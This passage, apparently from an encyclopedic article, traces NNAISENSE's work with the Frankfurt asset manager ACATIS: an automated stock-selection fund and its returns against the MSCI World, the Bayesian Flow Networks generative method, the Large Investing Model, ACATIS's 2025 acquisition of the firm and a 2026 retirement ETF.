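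## From stock selection to ownership by ACATIS

Finance was missing from that later list, but NNAISENSE was still working for ACATIS. Hendrik Leber and Claudia Giani-Leber founded the Frankfurt firm in 1994. It is a value investor, which means it looks for shares that cost less than a company's accounts suggest they are worth. The partnership led to a fund, and ACATIS says on the fund's page that it wanted AI to take over this analysis "for all companies and industries worldwide".

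### Quantenstein

The partners' first product was Quantenstein, a program that chose shares. Gravrand (2017) reported in *Swiss start-up and German fund manager to launch AI hedge fund* in March 2017 that they had been developing it for almost two years. Masci told Gravrand that it was "a portfolio manager which is completely automated". It took in share prices and other information about companies, and learned from past cases to predict what would follow.

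The data came from ACATIS. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, the company database covers 50,000 businesses, with more than 1,000 factors and records going back to 1986. One neuron might respond to a relation between sales and profit, and another to an unusual combination of growth, margin and market share.

In Mein Geld's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), a magazine supplement in which fund companies presented their own products, ACATIS described how the system built a portfolio. Several neural networks, including an LSTM, picked the shares and set their portfolio weights in a single process. ACATIS gave them no rules about what makes a good investment. Every six months the system learned from new data and revised its holdings. It could hold shares in up to 50 companies, all from developed countries and each worth more than €1 billion. People placed the trades but did not overrule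 the system's choices.

ACATIS tested the system by "walking forward", in which the networks learned from data up to a certain date, made predictions for the following period, and then repeated the process at the next date. This keeps future information out of the training. Leaks of such information are a common reason why trading systems look better in tests than in use.

Gravrand expected the partners to launch a hedge fund. In June 2017 ACATIS instead launched ACATIS AI Global Equities under UCITS, the European legal category for funds that ordinary investors can buy. Hedge funds commonly borrow money and sell shares they do not own, but UCITS rules limit borrowing and forbid such sales. ACATIS managed the fund and NNAISENSE contributed technology. ACATIS did not use the name Quantenstein in the 2019 supplement, but the partners, the timing and the full automation match, so this was very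 probably the fund Gravrand had heard about.

The founders planned to pay for research with commercial work, and a successful fund would have helped, but this one stayed small. It held €40.3 million in September 2023, according to Wagner and Wellner, two analysts at the Munich research firm FondsConsult. A factsheet from ACATIS (2025) put it at €35.8 million, and BAWAG's *ACATIS AI Global Equities* put it at €34.2 million in December 2025. The factsheet listed management fees of 0.58% to 1.43% a year, depending on the share class. At €35.8 million, that comes to between about €210,000 and €510,000 a year, which might have supported a few researchers, before ACATIS covered its own costs or paid NNAISENSE anything.

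### The fund's results

ACATIS wanted the fund to beat the MSCI World, an index of large and medium-sized companies in developed countries, by an average of three percentage points a year. The start was uneven. One share class lost 9.2% in 2018 and gained 26.4% in 2019, according to Twelve Data's *ACATIS AI Global Equities C*. For the next five years, ACATIS's factsheet gives the returns of another class beside those of the index:

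| Year | Fund | MSCI World | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.2% | 6.3% | −4.1 |
| 2021 | 39.5% | 31.1% | +8.4 |
| 2022 | −10.7% | −12.8% | +2.1 |
| 2023 | 10.8% | 19.6% | −8.8 |
| 2024 | 16.2% | 26.6% | −10.4 |

An investor who put in €100 at the start of 2020 would have had about €164 at the end of 2024, compared with €184 from the index. The fund earned about 10.4% a year and the index 13.0%. About one percentage point of the yearly gap came from the fund's costs, which an index does not have.

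The fund clearly missed its goal over these years, but the results are weaker evidence that the system was bad at choosing shares. The average shortfall was 2.6 points, but the yearly differences vary so much that its standard error is about 3.5 points, so bad luck could easily explain it.

A single good year is even less informative. Pöpsel (2023) wrote in the magazine Börse Online, in *Roboter am Investmentruder*, that the fund had met its three-point goal over the previous twelve months. ACATIS's factsheet shows the fund 2.1 points ahead of the index for the year to June 2023. In the following year, the fund gained 5.4% and the index 22.4%.

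In a letter to investors dated 31 December 2024, ACATIS acknowledged that the fund had lagged the MSCI World since launch and mainly blamed the model's focus on small and medium-sized companies. The index gives the largest companies the most weight, while the fund held about 50 companies in nearly equal amounts. ACATIS added that the fund had not lagged an equally weighted version of the index. Wagner and Wellner's comparison also fits this explanation, since the fund had beaten the average of similar funds for smaller companies over both one and three years to September 2023.

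By January 2026 ACATIS had made the equal-weighted index the fund's official benchmark. That is a fairer test of whether the system can pick the better of two similar companies. But the original promise was to beat the ordinary index by three points, and keeping up with an easier one is a much smaller achievement. Investors would still have done better in a cheap fund tracking the MSCI World.

The same letter announced that ACATIS would replace the selection algorithm for 2025. The old model was a graph neural network, which represents companies and the connections between them. It compared companies in pairs within each sector and looked six to twelve months ahead. The new model looks 18 months ahead and is a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of LSTM. ACATIS had compared 20 models and had run the best one in a separate index since April 2022, where it beat the fund by 20%.

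ACATIS called the new model "internal", so the fund's returns from 2025 onwards should not be credited to NNAISENSE. ACATIS also contributed to the earlier returns, since its own AI team prepared the data and adjusted the models. But in 2023 Wagner and Wellner still described the fund as run in cooperation with NNAISENSE.

### Bayesian Flow Networks

By then NNAISENSE had developed a generative model, a different kind of AI that learns from many examples and can then produce new ones that resemble them. *Bayesian Flow Networks* (Graves, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method closely related to the diffusion models used for making images. A diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. In a Bayesian Flow Network (BFN), the neural network works on the parameters of a probability distribution rather than on the noisy image itself. These parameters describe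 which values are likely for each part of the image at that step.

Alex Graves, previously at DeepMind, was the paper's first author. His co-authors were Rupesh Srivastava, Timothy Atkinson and Faustino Gomez, and all four listed NNAISENSE as their affiliation.

Take the brightness of a single pixel. The system's belief about it is a bell curve with mean μ and precision ρ. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a narrow curve and a confident belief. The system then receives a noisy measurement y with precision α and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

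new precision = ρ + α

new mean = (ρμ + αy) / (ρ + α)

If the system starts with μ = 0 and ρ = 1, a measurement of y = 0.8 with α = 3 raises the precision to 4 and the mean to 2.4/4 = 0.6. The mean moves three-quarters of the way to the measurement because the measurement supplies three-quarters of the total precision. A second measurement of 0.7 with α = 4 then raises the precision to 8 and the mean to 0.65.

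This rule treats every pixel separately, so it cannot use the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. The neural network adds that context by taking in the current estimates for all the pixels together and producing a second, better-informed set.

During training, the measurements are real data with noise added. The network learns to guess the real data from the beliefs it has been given. For continuous data such as brightness, training minimises

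E[ (α(t)/2) · ‖x − x̂‖² ]

where x is the real data, x̂ is the network's guess, α(t) is the rate at which evidence arrives at time t, and E is an average over training examples, times and random noise. Graves and colleagues derived this formula from data compression. The better the network predicts the next measurement, the fewer bits someone would need to send it.

When the system generates something new, it has no real data to measure, so it draws a measurement from the network's own prediction, adds noise, updates its estimates and runs the network again. The measurements become more precise as this repeats, until the network produces a finished example.

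The approach has a particular advantage for text, where diffusion is awkward because one letter cannot change gradually into another. A BFN works on probabilities, which can change smoothly. For example, the probability that the next letter is an "e" can rise steadily from 4% to 90%. The same basic procedure can therefore handle continuous measurements and separate categories with few changes.

In 2023, BFNs beat all known discrete diffusion models on text8, a standard test of predicting text one character at a time. However, Graves and colleagues described autoregressive models, which predict the next piece of text from the previous ones, as the state of the art in language. BFNs were also competitive on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Graves and colleagues suspected that BFNs might learn faster on large datasets because their inputs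 contain less noise, but they had not yet tested this.

### The Large Investing Model

NNAISENSE's Large Investing Model (LIM) applies generative AI to financial markets. ACATIS (2026) explains in its account of a May 2026 conference that the model generates thousands of plausible market scenarios, each covering many financial instruments at once. A second program, the optimiser, then searches for the portfolio with the best return for its risk across these scenarios.

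Each scenario has to include all the shares together because a portfolio's risk depends on how they move relative to one another. For example, shares A and B might each have an equal chance of gaining 20% or losing 10%, so each has an expected gain of 5%. They belong to similar companies and always move together. Share C moves independently of both and has an equal chance of gaining 18% or losing 10%, so its expected gain is only 4%.

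A and B have the best individual forecasts, but they rise and fall together, so a portfolio split equally between them loses 10% in half of all scenarios. An equal split between A and C has an expected gain of 4.5% and loses money only in the quarter of scenarios where both shares fall. Its standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for A and B. An optimiser given the joint scenarios would choose A and C, even though C is the least attractive share on its own.

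Investors have long used correlations for this purpose, usually assuming that returns follow a bell curve. Florian Trifterer, a partner at NNAISENSE, argued at the conference that bell curves are unsuitable for markets. For example, shares that normally move independently may fall together in a crash. A generative model could in principle learn this from past data, but crashes are rare, so it has few examples. The optimiser can also make the model's errors worse, because it favours investments whose risk the model underestimates or whose returns it overestimates. A controller trained in an inaccurate simulation of a factory has much the same problem.

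The LIM probably uses BFNs or something developed from them. When it announced the purchase, ACATIS credited the underlying technology to Graves and NNAISENSE and described it as a new generation of generative AI. It also wrote that the model combines economic, company and other data, and a method that handles several data types would be useful for this. ACATIS did not name BFNs, however, so the connection is an inference. The 2023 paper contains no tests on financial data, and good results on handwritten digits are little reason to expect good forecasts of share prices.

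### The sale

ACATIS bought NNAISENSE in October 2025 after more than ten years of collaboration, gaining exclusive access to the LIM and the right to develop it further. NNAISENSE's headquarters and research would stay in Lugano.

ACATIS had moved its AI fund to an internal model nine months earlier, so it seems to have bought NNAISENSE mainly for the LIM and the people who could develop it, rather than for the older stock-selection system. ACATIS presented the LIM as an addition to the AI it already used.

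The deal makes more sense when compared with ACATIS's total assets than with its small AI fund. The firm managed around €10 billion in June 2025. If the model raised the return on all of those assets by a tenth of a percentage point, ACATIS's investors would gain about €10 million a year. With a single owner, NNAISENSE no longer had to find a new customer for every project, but it gave up the chance to sell the LIM to anyone else. ACATIS did not mention NNAISENSE's industrial customers in the announcement.

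### The 2026 ETF

The first public fund known to use the LIM is the ACATIS Altersvorsorgedepot UCITS ETF, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that investors can buy and sell on a stock exchange like a share. "Altersvorsorgedepot" means a securities account for retirement savings. A German pension reform created state-subsidised accounts of this kind in March 2026, and the fund began trading on Deutsche Börse's Xetra exchange on 8 May (Deutsche Börse, 2026).

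The ETF started with €10 million of seed money and has estimated total costs of 0.70% a year, according to ACATIS's launch announcement, *Clever vorsorgen* (2026). It holds about 50 shares, each weighted between 0.5% and 5%, and changes its holdings every three months. It aims to beat the ordinary MSCI World, with no stated margin.

People make more of the decisions in this fund than they did in the 2017 fund. NNAISENSE's model chooses from 300 to 350 companies that ACATIS's fund managers have already examined and that are all in the firm's other actively managed funds. People also decide how much to invest in each country, and the split between sectors follows the MSCI World. The model puts together the portfolio within these limits. The official portfolio manager is another company, NaroAM.

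This is a sensible way to introduce a new model, since the limits prevent it from putting a large part of the fund into one mistaken forecast. But it makes the model's contribution harder to measure. If the ETF beats the MSCI World, the reason might be the managers' original choice of companies. A better test would be whether the ETF regularly beats a simple portfolio of all 300 to 350 companies with the same split between countries and sectors.

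By early December 2026 the ETF had traded for seven months. The older fund had beaten its index by eight points in one year and trailed it by ten in another, so seven months of returns were very weak evidence of the LIM's quality.

### The planned fund and current leadership

At the time of the sale, NNAISENSE also planned to use the LIM "in the near future" in a market-neutral fund. Such a fund buys shares expected to do well and bets against shares expected to do badly, so that market-wide movements largely cancel out. Its profits would depend much more directly on the model's forecasts than the ETF's do. ACATIS does not appear to have launched this fund. When it described the model's use in May 2026, it named only the ETF.

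Gomez is probably still NNAISENSE's chief executive, as no successor seems to have been announced. He was the only one of the five founders whom ACATIS named in a current role when it bought the company. Trifterer presented the LIM at the 2026 conference. At the same event, Leber announced that Thorsten Schrieber would become chief executive of ACATIS on 1 July, if the German financial regulator approved. Leber planned to stay on the management board and spend more time managing portfolios.
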